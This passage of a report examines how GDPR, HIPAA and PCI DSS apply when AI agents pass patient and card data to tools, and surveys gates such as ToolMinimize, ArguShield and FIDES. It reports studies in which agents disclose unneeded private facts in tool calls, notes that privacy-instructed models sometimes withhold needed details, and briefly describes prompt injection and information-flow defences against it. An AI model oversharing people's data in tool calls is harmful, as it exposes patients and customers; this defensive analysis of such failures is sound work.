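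These schemes all keep the PAN from the language model, but some company still has to collect it. If the agent's developer runs the form where the customer types the number, PCI DSS applies to that form. The schemes also can't protect a card number that a customer pastes into the chat for the agent to enter in an ordinary web checkout. And they cover only purchases, whereas the Madrid shop's agent encounters the card number weeks later, in a letter from a bank.

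### Why pseudonymised data usually remain personal data

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but replacing names with codes rarely makes data anonymous. Under the GDPR, this is pseudonymisation, which means that linking the data to a person requires additional information, such as a lookup table, that the organisation keeps separately. In guidelines adopted in January 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded that pseudonymised data are still personal data if someone could use additional information to link them to an individual (EDPB, 2025). According to the EDPB's summary of the guidelines, this is true even when another party keeps that information.

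The EU's highest court took a more qualified view eight months later, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It pseudonymised some of the comments and passed them to the consulting firm Deloitte. Several of the people complained that nobody had told them comments would be shared with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed, and the SRB challenged its decision in court.

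The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) holds that pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person", because pseudonymisation can prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the SRB had a duty to inform people about the recipients of their data, and the court judged that duty from the SRB's viewpoint when it collected the comments. The SRB knew then who had written them, so it did not matter whether Deloitte could find out. The court sent the case back to the General Court.

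The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that the findings apply equally to the GDPR because both laws define personal data in essentially the same way. The Madrid shop must therefore tell customers about its model provider, or at least the category of recipient it belongs to, even if the provider sees only "Customer 1".

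Under the EDPB's later draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the shop cannot treat the provider's copy as anonymous for most agents, although the ruling might seem to allow it because the provider cannot look up who Customer 1 is. A company that processes data on a controller's behalf must use the controller's viewpoint. In one of the EDPB's examples, an online retailer sends extracts from customer records to an outside agency for analysis. The retailer can identify the customers, so the extracts are personal data for both companies. The EDPB reasons that controllers could otherwise avoid the GDPR by outsourcing the work.

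A model provider that acts only on the shop's instructions is in the same position as that agency. The shop still needs a processor contract with it, and the rules on transfers outside Europe still apply. Under HIPAA, the Ohio hospital can keep the table that links placeholders to patients and still treat the coded text as de-identified, provided it meets the rest of the standard. But under GDPR, a hospital in Madrid that sent the same text to its model provider would still be sending personal health data.

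A recipient that uses the data for its own purposes can rely on its own viewpoint. The draft gives the example of a hospital that sends coded extracts to an independent research institute. Even then, several conditions limit the exemption:

- If the recipient is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to identify the people, the data are personal for the recipient too.
- A contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical measures.
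- If an organisation stores personal and anonymous records together and does not treat them separately, it must treat the whole set as personal data.
- A code can identify someone without revealing a name, if a company uses the code to recognise that person and treat them differently.

An agent that refers to the same customer as "Customer 1" in every conversation creates such a code. Using new placeholders for each task would make it harder to build a profile, but the dispute file would still not be anonymous. Under the draft, data are clearly not anonymous if an organisation is using them to evaluate or treat a specific individual in a particular way, and deciding whether to refund one customer seems to fit that description. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, so the final text may differ.

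Pseudonymisation is still worthwhile. The EDPB describes it as a safeguard that can help an organisation meet its duties, and leaked dispute records do less harm if they contain codes instead of names. Pseudonymisation also needs no separate legal basis, because the basis for the original processing covers it.

### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology rules. The draft would add three sentences to the definition, according to Millendorf's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*. Information would no longer be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if another organisation could, including one that might later receive the information.

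The wording could have helped a model provider argue that "Customer 1" was not personal data when the provider held it. Regulators objected, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The member states had already removed the wording from a draft compromise in February 2026, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026).

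On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position that would keep the current definition and add wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person counts as identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position. *Ranking* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament have proposed to the parts on the GDPR and online privacy. The existing definition applies until the institutions agree on a new law, and the Council's position makes the Commission's version less likely to be adopted.

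### The dispute notice with a token

Suppose the Madrid shop decides that its agent should never see a PAN. The bank's dispute notice still arrives with the full number, so the shop changes the software that receives the notice. Before the agent opens the notice, this software sends the number to the payment processor and replaces it with the processor's token. It also keeps the last four digits, which the agent can quote in its reply to the bank.

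The processor gave the shop the same token when the customer first paid, so the order database already contains it. The agent finds the order by searching for the token, then sends the token to the processor to request the transaction details. The processor links the token to the card in its own system, so the agent never needs the real card number.

The software that receives the notice and any mailbox or folder that keeps the original remain in scope for PCI DSS. The model provider and the agent's memory and logs can stay out of scope if no PAN reaches them and they cannot recover one. Giving the agent a tool that converts tokens back into card numbers could bring them into scope, as could a scanned attachment if the software checks only text. The shop might avoid some of this work by asking its bank or processor to send notices with truncated numbers.

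The token does much less to protect the customer's other data. His name, address and order are still in the file, and PCI DSS doesn't cover them once the PAN is gone. The shop can replace his name with a placeholder and give the agent only the order he disputes. Even then, the file is still personal data, so the shop still needs the processor contract.

For the web search, the shop can send only the street address. The search company then doesn't learn the customer's name or that he disputes a charge. An address can still point to a household, particularly if only one person lives there, so even this query may contain personal data.

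### When the recipient needs to know who the patient is

The method works less well for the Ohio hospital's request to the insurer. The insurer has to match the request to one of its members, which it cannot do with "Patient 1". It needs a member number, and usually a name and date of birth, so the hospital cannot remove these. The hospital may lawfully disclose them to obtain payment.

The hospital can still keep identifiers from the model by having its software insert the real values just before it sends the request. This works for separate fields such as the member number. An error or a manipulated instruction in the model's text is also less likely to expose the patient's identity, since the model never had it.

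The clinical reason is harder to de-identify. An insurer may want to know when the back pain began and how long the patient tried physiotherapy before her doctor ordered a scan. Safe Harbor does not allow exact dates. The software can replace them with intervals, such as "seven weeks of physiotherapy", but if the text says the treatment ended yesterday, a provider that knows when the request arrived can work out the date. The chart may also describe an unusual injury or job that identifies the patient even when no item on the checklist remains.

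HIPAA has a middle category called a limited data set, which removes names and other direct identifiers but may keep dates, towns and ZIP codes. A hospital can't use this category for prior authorisation, which HIPAA classes as payment, because it may disclose a limited data set only for research, public health or health care operations, under a data use agreement. If the text sent to the model keeps the dates and no expert has approved it, the text is still PHI and the model provider still needs a BAA.

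The insurer's reply may also contain the patient's name, her earlier claims and her spouse's name, and the software must replace all of these before the model reads it. Some agents operate a portal from screenshots. The software would then have to cover the identifiers in every screenshot, including those on pages that the hospital's developers have never seen.

Some tasks require identifiers. If the portal shows two members with the same name, somebody has to compare dates of birth and addresses to choose the right one, and an agent that sees only placeholders cannot. Ordinary software can compare the fields if they match exactly, and a clerk can decide if they do not, but the agent then completes less of the work on its own. If the hospital wants the agent to do this step, it has to let the agent see the identifiers.

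## The third approach: check and trim each call before it runs

Under the third approach, the hospital puts a gate between the agent and its tools. The gate reads each call and allows, blocks or changes it before the tool receives anything. The hospital does this because an agent that has read a patient's name and diagnosis can repeat them in any later call. Contracts do not control what the model writes in a call, and placeholders do not help when the agent has to see real identifiers.

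The approach's main supporters are security and privacy researchers, who have found that agents overshare during ordinary work, even without an attacker. *AgentRaft* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a payment date in a transaction log and email it to an auditor. The tool that reads the log returns full financial details, so the auditor can receive far more than the date, even after signing every contract the company asked for.

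*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents send a tool facts it does not need. The researchers gave nine agents 1,150 invented business workflows and marked which facts each tool needed. The agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the work. But they also made between 16.5% and 28.6% of the possible unnecessary disclosures, depending on the model. The average was 33% in medical workflows and 34% in customer disputes. In one case, GPT-5.5 handled a patient's outpatient visit and then wrote a handoff note for another team. The note included her symptom, phone number, insurance type and the last digits of her payment card, although the team needed little more than the status and the next step.

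The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to share less, but the evidence that it works is mixed. In *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026), three older models still overshared in 36% to 76% of calls after such an instruction. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) tested four newer Chinese models. On everyday tasks, a privacy instruction cut the share of values they wrongly sent from 84% to about 4%, but task success fell from 97% to 75%. Newer models may therefore obey the instruction but withhold details the tool needs.

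### Lists of approved tools

The simplest gate checks each call against a list of tools the agent may use. Such a gate would have stopped the Ohio hospital's call to the translation service that had not signed a BAA. It also blocks calls to services that the model has made up, as models sometimes do. The AEPD recommends a catalogue that records each service's version and its reliability in different contexts.

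The guidelines also suggest a narrower list for each purpose. An agent that looks up regulations, for example, does not need web access if the organisation keeps an up-to-date collection of them. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026), a study of medical agents, similarly recommends not giving patient-record tools to agents whose task is clinical reasoning.

A list of approved tools does not limit what the agent sends to them. If the insurer's portal is on the list, the agent can send it a procedure code or the patient's whole chart.

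The organisation also needs accurate information about each tool before approving it. MCP lets developers annotate a tool, for example as read-only or as contacting outside systems. In a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the standard's maintainers warn that these annotations are only hints, because a dishonest server operator can describe tools falsely. A proposal to add sensitivity labels, written with GitHub and OpenAI, was still a draft in March 2026. To guarantee that a tool cannot leak data, the maintainers recommend network controls or running it in isolation.

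### Rules on arguments

A more detailed gate also checks what is in the call. *Progent* (2025) describes a system in which each rule applies to one tool and allows or forbids a call depending on its arguments. A rule can also specify what happens after the gate blocks a call. The hospital could allow the email tool only if the recipient's address matches the one in the patient's file. The Madrid shop could forbid any web search containing a number that passes the card-number checksum.

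Staff can read such rules, and the same call always gets the same result. The rules work best on arguments with a fixed format, such as addresses, amounts and account numbers.

The disadvantage is that the agent may not finish its task if the gate blocks a call. Li and Xu tested a checker that blocked every call containing highly sensitive data if the tool belonged to an outside company. The agent completed only 3% of their 60 scenarios, because nearly all involved such data. A looser version, which blocked only health and financial data, raised this to 37%. Both rules were blunt, and one written for a particular tool should do better. Still, every prior authorisation request contains health data, so the hospital cannot forbid the agent to send any.

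### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and updates the label as the data move through the system. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a version for AI agents, and described it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). One kind of label lists who may read the data. When the agent combines two documents, only people on both lists may read the result. Before a call runs, FIDES checks that everyone who would receive the data is on the list.

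Another label records whether the data came from a trusted source. This protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. The software can refuse any important action that the model chose after reading untrusted text. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo, a test suite for agent security.

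Labels could also help with the mistake in the AWS example, where a search returned a case note about an unrelated patient. If the note's label did not list the caseworker's outside recipients, the gate would not send them anything the model wrote after reading the note.

But the gate would also refuse calls that used nothing from the note. Software cannot reliably work out which parts of its input a model used to write a sentence. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), it can only assume that the output carries the labels of everything the model read. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that the labels can therefore quickly become too restrictive. *SPA* (2026), a more recent system, rejects the whole call if even one argument is unsuitable.

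FIDES reduces this problem by keeping restricted data out of the text the main model reads. The main model receives only the name of a stored item, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If it needs information from the item, a separate model without tools reads the item and returns an answer in a limited format, such as yes or no.

Labels control who may receive data, but they don't limit the data to what the recipient needs. If the label on a chart lists the insurer as a permitted reader, the gate will let the whole chart through. The hospital could label each part of the chart separately, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how finely to label a model's input as an unsolved problem.

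The agent's choice of tools can also reveal information, whatever the arguments contain. If an agent contacts a cancer clinic's booking system, for example, an observer can guess why. FIDES does not prevent such indirect leaks. *SPILLage* (2026) describes a similar problem with web agents, whose clicks and choice of filters can reveal information about the user to a website even if the agent types nothing private.

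### How ToolMinimize rewrites a call

A gate can also change the arguments and let the call continue. Li and Xu, of Case Western Reserve University, presented ToolMinimize at a conference in August 2026 as a program that does this without changes to the model or the tools. It processes each call in four stages:

1. **Classify.** The software searches the arguments for ten categories of private data. It uses more than 40 text patterns, along with lists that catch indirect clues, such as the name of a cancer hospital.
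2. **Score.** It calculates a privacy cost for the call and records it, even if the organisation has turned rewriting off.
3. **Analyse.** It reads the tool's schema, which lists the fields the tool accepts, and works out which of them the tool needs. It also has specific rules for common tools. A weather service, for example, needs only a city.
4. **Rewrite.** It changes the arguments so that they contain as little private data as the tool can work with.

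The last stage uses four operations. Removal deletes an optional field that the tool does not need. Generalisation makes a value less precise, for example by replacing a street address with a city. Substitution inserts an invented value in a valid format, such as "user@example.com". Truncation shortens a value, for example by rounding map coordinates or cutting a nine-digit ZIP code to five digits. If the software fails during this process, it blocks the call by default. An organisation can instead let the original call through, with or without asking the user to confirm.

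The privacy cost (PC) of a call is a sum over all the private items that the software finds:

PC = Σ (S × E × N)

- S is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. Health data, financial data and direct identifiers score 4, and locations score 3.
- E is the exposure. It is 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device, 0.5 for a remote tool from the same provider, 0.8 for an outside company with a data protection contract and 1.0 for one without.
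- N is 1 if the tool does not need the item and 0 if it does.

In Li and Xu's example, a user asks for the weather forecast near her oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The agent sends the weather service the centre's name and full address. The name scores 4 because it suggests she has cancer, and the street address and ZIP code score 3 each. The service has no contract and needs none of these items, so E and N are both 1 and the total is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. ToolMinimize replaces the text with "New York, NY". The city is still a location, but the service needs it, so the total falls to 0.

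If the weather company had signed a data protection contract, the original call would have scored 8, which is a fifth lower, whereas trimming the call reduces the score to zero. This comparison depends on the weights Li and Xu chose, and they describe the sensitivity levels as "a technical approximation of harm, not a compliance determination".

A score of 0 also does not mean that the data are de-identified. A request to the insurer with the patient's name and member number could score 0, because the insurer needs both, but it would still contain PHI. A five-digit ZIP code is also too specific for HIPAA's Safe Harbor, which allows at most the first three digits.

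### How well ToolMinimize works

Li and Xu first measured how much models overshare without this check. They wrote 20 everyday requests, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office, and gave them to three models, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to minimise private data. When asked to email a manager for a day off, all three models mentioned the user's "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs". Models overshared on requests about addiction, child custody, sexual health clinics, rehab and bankruptcy even with the privacy instructions.

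They then ran 90 longer scenarios through the three models, which produced 307 tool calls, and compared the privacy cost before and after rewriting.

| Model | Calls that overshared, ordinary instructions | Calls that overshared, privacy instructions | Reduction in privacy cost with ToolMinimize |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% | 90.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0% | 76.2% | 81.2% |

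Every rewritten call kept a valid format and all the fields the tool needed. The median delay was 1.77 milliseconds, which a user would not notice. A few calls with very long arguments took more than ten seconds, so Li and Xu recommend stopping the classification stage after two seconds.

These results probably overstate how well the software would work in a hospital today. The three models date from 2024 and were old by August 2026. Hu and colleagues found that much newer models still overshare, but the percentages may no longer hold. Li and Xu also wrote most of the scenarios themselves and decided which data each one needed. On 50 scenarios that they had not tailored to the software, the privacy cost still fell by 89%, but the software kept everything the task required in only 60% of them.

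A valid call can also fail to produce the right result. Li and Xu ran 20 tasks from start to finish on simulated services, and 16 gave equivalent results. In the other four, the software had deleted an address from a request for directions. The reductions also count only the private data that the software detected, so an identifier it misses reaches the tool unchanged and isn't counted.

The software reduced the privacy cost by 79% even on tool descriptions from 25 public MCP servers, none of which marked the minimum data needed.

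### Asking a person before sending

Fu and Fu's gate, ArguShield, checks where each value in a call came from, whether the task needs it and whether the recipient should have it. Fixed rules then determine whether the gate sends the value, removes it or holds it until the user approves. The gate does not make values less precise.

The gate was tested on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. The share of values that reached a tool without the necessary approval fell from 84% to 9% on everyday tasks, and from 76% to 6% on tasks with stricter limits. Task success stayed at about 97% if the user approved every request. The gate did worst with preferences and scheduling details. On everyday tasks, it released 55% of the values of this kind that it should have held or removed. For medical, financial and similarly serious data, the figure was 2% or less.

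The gate also worked on tools that Fu and Fu had not designed. With tool descriptions from 26 public MCP servers, it cut the same kind of leak from 84% to 3%. Removing the check on the recipient increased leaks more than removing either of the other checks. A hospital that builds its own gate might therefore begin by specifying what each recipient may have.

### What the Spanish regulator advises

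The AEPD's guidelines, published six months before ToolMinimize, recommend several of the same controls. They suggest checking the arguments of each tool call and using rigid formats to catch errors. They also suggest filtering data as it passes between the agent's steps, to detect and remove personal data that the next step does not need. Where necessary, a user should have to take a deliberate action before the agent sends data to third parties.

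In the AEPD's view, an organisation should apply data minimisation to each operation as well as to the task as a whole. In its example, an agent that answers emails does not need the recipient's name to check the grammar of a reply. The agent needs the name to send the reply, but does not need to analyse the text at that point.

The guidelines present these controls as options, so the Madrid shop could choose others. But the authority that issued the guidelines would also investigate a complaint against the shop, and the controls show what it considers feasible.

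The AEPD also recommends checking what tools send back, which ToolMinimize does not do. A gate that checks only outgoing tool calls does not stop the chart from reaching the model provider, so the hospital still needs a BAA with the provider. A filter on the tool's reply could reduce the chart to the relevant pages before it reaches the model. In the AWS example, a filter could reduce the full member record to the coverage status and network.

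### When the tool requires free text

The strongest objection to trimming concerns fields that the model can fill with any text. A gate can easily delete an optional date of birth but cannot delete the clinical reason from a prior authorisation request. Such fields are common. Fu and Fu cite a study of 2,344 tool descriptions for custom versions of ChatGPT, which found that 37% of the descriptions had at least one loosely defined text field.

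Models also tend to overshare in free-text fields. Hu and colleagues found that more than 80% of entries in message, description and work-note fields contained at least one fact the recipient did not need. They conclude that limiting a tool's structured fields is not enough, because the model can still put the same facts in a note.

If the schema marks a field as necessary, the basic version of ToolMinimize treats everything in that field as necessary. When agents in the tests sent emails that needlessly mentioned a recent job loss, the software scored them 0 and changed nothing. Li and Xu therefore added an optional layer in which GPT-4o judges whether each private item is essential to the task. On their own scenarios, this raised the average reduction in privacy cost from 71% to 91% and added about 800 milliseconds to each call.

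ArguShield makes one decision for each value, so it would presumably send, hold or remove a long clinical note as a whole.

The hospital could avoid some of this by having the agent fill in separate fields for the symptoms, the weeks of physiotherapy and any earlier scans, instead of writing the note freely. Ordinary software could then combine the fields into the text the portal requires. This would work for common requests but not for unusual cases, where the doctor's explanation matters most.

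### Clinical facts that the gate removes by mistake

ToolMinimize gives health data its highest sensitivity score and, for tools without specific rules, generalises free text that contains it. This protects privacy, but in a hospital the most sensitive fact may also be the one the recipient most needs. A history of cancer can justify an early scan for back pain, and the insurer might refuse the request if the gate replaced that history with "a previous condition". In the translated instructions, replacing "pacemaker" with a vague phrase could be dangerous, since an MRI scanner can interfere with a pacemaker.

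These studies show that gates remove too much, though none of them measured medical harm. ToolMinimize changed 10% of the scenarios in a set that contained no private data. Of ArguShield's errors, 43% withheld too much, 18% released too much, and the rest were unnecessary requests for approval.

Human approval helps only if the approver pays attention. ArguShield held about a fifth of the values in completed tasks for approval, and Fu and Fu simulated the approver's answers. A clerk who handles dozens of requests a day might approve them all without reading, which Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. The clerk would also be deciding about someone else's data, so the approval would not count as the patient's consent.

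For clinical text, it would be safer for the gate to hold a doubtful call than to rewrite it. A nurse could then remove what the insurer does not need without changing the medical meaning. The hospital can reduce the number of doubtful calls by recording in advance which fields each tool needs. Li and Xu estimate that this takes 5 to 15 minutes per tool.

### When the gate is another recipient

Like the software that inserts placeholders, a gate has to read the data it protects. Many organisations will buy one as part of an MCP gateway, a single connection point between an agent and all its MCP servers. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven of these products, including one from AWS. If a vendor hosts the gateway, the vendor can see everything the agent sends through it, which is more than any single tool receives. The hospital would then need a BAA with the vendor, and the Madrid shop would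 need a processor contract. If the shop's gate scans calls for card numbers, the gate is in scope for PCI DSS.

An organisation can avoid adding another recipient of the data by running the gate on its own machines. The basic version of ToolMinimize needs no outside service. The prototype in *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) connects agents to medical devices and checks, redacts and logs the data on the same computer as the agent. The USENIX conference talk *Shadow Data in Tool Calls* presents a program that generalises outgoing requests on a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer.

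A gate that has to understand free text is harder to keep local. ToolMinimize's optional layer sends private items to GPT-4o to check whether the tool should receive them, so OpenAI may see data that the gate then removes. *Accessed, never disclosed* says a model-based gate adds "an extra model call and a second data processor", and recommends one only when the software must infer the purpose of a call from free text.

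The hospital can limit this drawback in two ways. It could run a small language model on its own machines, which the AEPD suggests for filtering, although a small model may judge clinical text less well. It could also send the check to the provider of the agent's main model, which has already received the chart under a BAA. This would take more time but would not involve another company.

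## Who is responsible when an agent sends a record to another company

Regulators largely agree that the organisation that deploys an agent is responsible when the agent sends a record to another company. The agent itself cannot be held responsible, because it cannot sign a contract, pay a fine or answer a patient's complaint.

The AEPD describes agents as "means" of processing data. Under the GDPR, whoever decides the purposes and means of processing is the controller. A shop that chooses to handle disputes with an agent is deciding the means, so it remains the controller, just as it would if it bought a new database. It must make sure the work complies with the law and manage any new risks the agent brings. The AEPD's list of threats includes organisations shifting all responsibility onto the people who use or supervise the agent.

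The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, takes the same view under the UK's version of the GDPR. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its report on agents, states that an agent is not a legal entity, and that an organisation remains responsible for how it uses personal information even if it blames its agent for a mistake. The ICO accepts that developers and deployers do not fully control what an agent does, but they do decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate.

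The UK report carries less weight than the Spanish guidelines because the ICO's *Next steps* describes it as "early-stage thinking" and tells readers not to treat it as guidance. Skadden's *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026), a law firm's summary, dates the report to 8 January 2026 and suggests that companies compare their own practice with it. The ICO is preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which will have implications for agents.

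PCI SSC also wants a named person to answer for what an agent does. Its AI principles, which are guidance too, state that "ultimate responsibility must come down to a single individual", even when a large team runs the system. AI systems cannot take on responsibility, according to the principles, so an organisation should not give them roles in which somebody formally accepts it, such as approving a change on management's behalf or looking after encryption keys.

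This does not require a person to approve every call. The council allows AI to advise on a decision and to act once a person has approved it. For software updates, the council's example, a person can give blanket approval if a risk analysis supports it. By the same logic, the Madrid shop's head of payments could approve all token lookups in advance, and would then be responsible for any that go wrong.

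So the hospital and the shop are responsible for their agents. The duties of the company that receives a tool call are harder to work out because they depend on its role, and HIPAA, PCI DSS and GDPR each have their own test for determining that role.

### The Spanish regulator's list of cases

The AEPD classifies recipients by its comparison with a person doing the same job, and then considers any extra processing by the agent's components. It describes several kinds of call:

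- The agent looks up information that is not about anyone, such as opening hours or the price of a share, and the service cannot link the request to a user. The service has no role under data protection law.
- The agent sends out text without personal data, for example for translation, storage or analysis. The service again has no role, unless it links the request to a user in order to do its job, perhaps by remembering earlier requests. In that case it is a processor.
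- The agent sends personal data to a service of this kind as part of its task. The service is a processor.
- The agent collects personal data from another organisation, such as a public register or a car rental firm that holds an employee's bills. Both organisations are controllers.
- The agent passes personal data to an organisation with its own reasons for having them. The AEPD would analyse this relationship as if there were no agent. When a clinic's agent sends treatment costs to the patient's insurer, for example, both are controllers.
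- Another company supplies the entire agent. That company is a processor, in the same way as a travel agency that books trips for a business.

A tool provider's role under GDPR can depend on the data in each call. If an agent at a hospital in Madrid sent parking directions to a translation service, the service would have no role, but it would become a processor if the agent sent it a patient's letter. The hospital therefore cannot classify a tool from its name or description. It has to consider what the agent might send, and if the tool accepts free text, it is safer to assume that this will eventually include personal data.

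The AEPD requires the controller to document these data flows, including every third party and its role. A company's role under the GDPR depends on what it does with the data, whatever it calls itself.

The shop's web search is harder to classify. On the AEPD's list, a service that receives personal data as part of a task is a processor. But a search company may also keep queries for its own purposes, such as improving its product or selling advertising. It would then be a controller for that use, and the shop would need a legal basis for giving it the customer's data. The shop has to read the search company's terms to find out whether it uses queries this way.

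### Who counts as a business associate

Under HIPAA, a business associate is a "person" outside the covered entity's workforce who handles PHI on that entity's behalf, according to *General Administrative Requirements* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. A person can be a human being, trust, partnership, corporation or other entity. An AI agent is none of these, so the definition applies to the company that runs it.

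A healthcare provider that receives PHI to treat a patient is not a business associate. If the Ohio hospital's agent sends the referral to an outside imaging centre that will perform the MRI, the centre needs no BAA because it is treating the patient.

A company can become a business associate without signing anything. When HHS proposed the rules that it finalised in the Federal Register (2013), it said the definition covers subcontractors who act on a business associate's behalf, "even if the business associate has failed to enter into" a contract. HHS wanted protection to continue when work moved to another company. The basic definition of a business associate does not mention a contract either. HIPAA's Security Rule therefore applied to the translation service from the moment it received the patient's letter, even if its operator did not know about HIPAA.

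### The exception for mere carriers

Companies that only transport information are not business associates. HHS calls them conduits, and its examples are the US Postal Service, United Parcel Service and internet service providers that only transmit data. A telephone company is still a conduit if it occasionally looks at what passes through its network to check that it is arriving.

HHS describes the conduit exception as "a narrow one". The main test is whether the company's opportunity to see the data is brief or lasting. A company that stores PHI is a business associate even if nobody there ever looks at it. HHS's question-and-answer page *Can a CSP be considered to be a "conduit"* applies this even to a cloud service provider (CSP) that stores only encrypted data and does not have the key. A company that both transmits and stores PHI for a customer is also a business associate for the transmission.

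Access to PHI matters as well as storage. HHS gives the example of an organisation that helps hospitals exchange records over a network and locates each patient's files. The organisation needs access to PHI to do this, so it is not a conduit.

The internet provider that carries the agent's calls is therefore a conduit, but an email company that stores the hospital's mailboxes is not. The vendor of a hosted MCP gateway would struggle to argue that it is a conduit if the gateway inspects each call to decide whether to block it. A model provider that deletes every chart immediately has a slightly better argument, since its access is brief. But HHS still seems unlikely to treat it as a conduit, because its service is to process the chart's contents, not just deliver them.

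### Apps that the patient chooses

A patient may want her own agent to collect her records from the hospital. HHS dealt with an older version of this situation in 2013, when companies were selling online accounts, called personal health records, where patients keep their own medical information.

If the patient authorises the hospital in writing to send her data to such a company, the company is working for her and is not the hospital's business associate. This is true even if the hospital and the company have connected their systems and signed an agreement on technical formats or confidentiality. But if the hospital hires the company to offer the accounts to its patients, the company is a business associate. One company can do both, and HIPAA then applies only to the accounts it runs for hospitals.

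The same reasoning should apply to a patient's personal agent. Its developer has no HIPAA duties towards the hospital, and HIPAA no longer protects the copy of the chart that the developer receives. If the hospital offers the same agent to patients under its own brand, the hospital needs a BAA with the developer.

### How PCI DSS divides the work

PCI DSS has its own exception for carriers. A company that supplies only a network connection is not a service provider.

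The merchant must keep a record of which requirements each provider meets, which the merchant meets itself and which they share. Companies usually record this in a table called a responsibility matrix. For a hosted model, the provider might be responsible for locking its data centre and updating its servers. The merchant would be responsible for deciding who can use the account and what its agent sends to the model, and both would have to keep logs.

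PCI DSS binds companies through their contracts, so the split of responsibility depends on agreement, unlike under HIPAA and GDPR. If the shop's agent accidentally puts a PAN into a web search, the shop alone must answer to its bank, because the search company never agreed to follow the standard. HIPAA is a law, so a translation service can become a business associate by receiving a letter.

### The roles in the two examples

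The Ohio hospital has no duties under the GDPR, but the last column below gives the role each recipient would have under it if the hospital were in Madrid.

| Recipient of the hospital's data | Role under HIPAA | Role under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Business associate | Processor |
| Insurer | Covered entity acting for itself | Separate controller |
| Company that runs the MCP server for the insurer's portal | Business associate of whichever side hired it | Processor for whichever side hired it |
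| Translation service | Business associate, even without a contract | Processor |
| Email company | Business associate, because it stores messages | Processor |
| Outside host of the agent's memory or logs | Business associate, even if it cannot read the data | Processor |
| Imaging centre | Provider treating the patient | Usually a separate controller |
| Developer of an app the patient chose | None | Usually a separate controller |

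The role of the company that runs the MCP server is the one most likely to be confused. If the insurer hired the company to run its portal, the hospital is simply sending data to the insurer. If a developer at the hospital found the server in a public directory, the company is working for the hospital and needs a business associate agreement (BAA). The agent's request could be identical in both cases, so the hospital has to find out who operates the server and for whom.

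For the shop, the table assumes that the agent still receives the full card number.

| Recipient of the shop's data | Role under the GDPR | Role under PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Processor | Service provider |
| Host of the customer database | Processor | Service provider if it holds card numbers or can affect their security |
| Payment processor | Processor when it follows the shop's instructions; controller for its own legal duties, such as fraud checks | Service provider |
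| The customer's bank | Separate controller | Has its own duties as the card's issuer; not the shop's provider |
| Web search company | Processor if it only answers the query; controller for any use of its own | None, if the query contains no card data |

### When companies share responsibility under the GDPR

Two companies that decide together why and how to process personal data are joint controllers under Article 26 of the GDPR. Suppose the Madrid shop and a fraud-detection firm set up a tool that pools dispute records from many shops to find repeat offenders, and both use the results. They must agree which company will handle each duty and tell customers the main points of the agreement. Customers can still exercise their rights against either company.

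A company can also become a joint controller by connecting another company's tool. Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop, put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the EU held that the shop and Facebook were jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, but that the shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with it afterwards. A shop that connects its agent to a tool whose operator collects data for its own benefit may be in a similar position.

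If a processor breaks the regulation by deciding the purposes and means of processing itself, Article 28(10) treats it as a controller for that processing. A model provider that trained its models on the shop's dispute files, against the shop's instructions, would be responsible for that training as a controller.

That does not automatically excuse the shop. The AEPD lists retraining among the ways a recipient may reuse data. It accepts that such reuse can be lawful, but expects the controller to watch for it diligently, for example by checking the service's terms. Agents make this harder because they can accept terms on their own. The AEPD warns that an agent might, by mistake or because of an attack, give consent or enter into a contract in exchange for access to a service such as a news site. The recipient might then claim permission for uses that nobody at the shop had considered.

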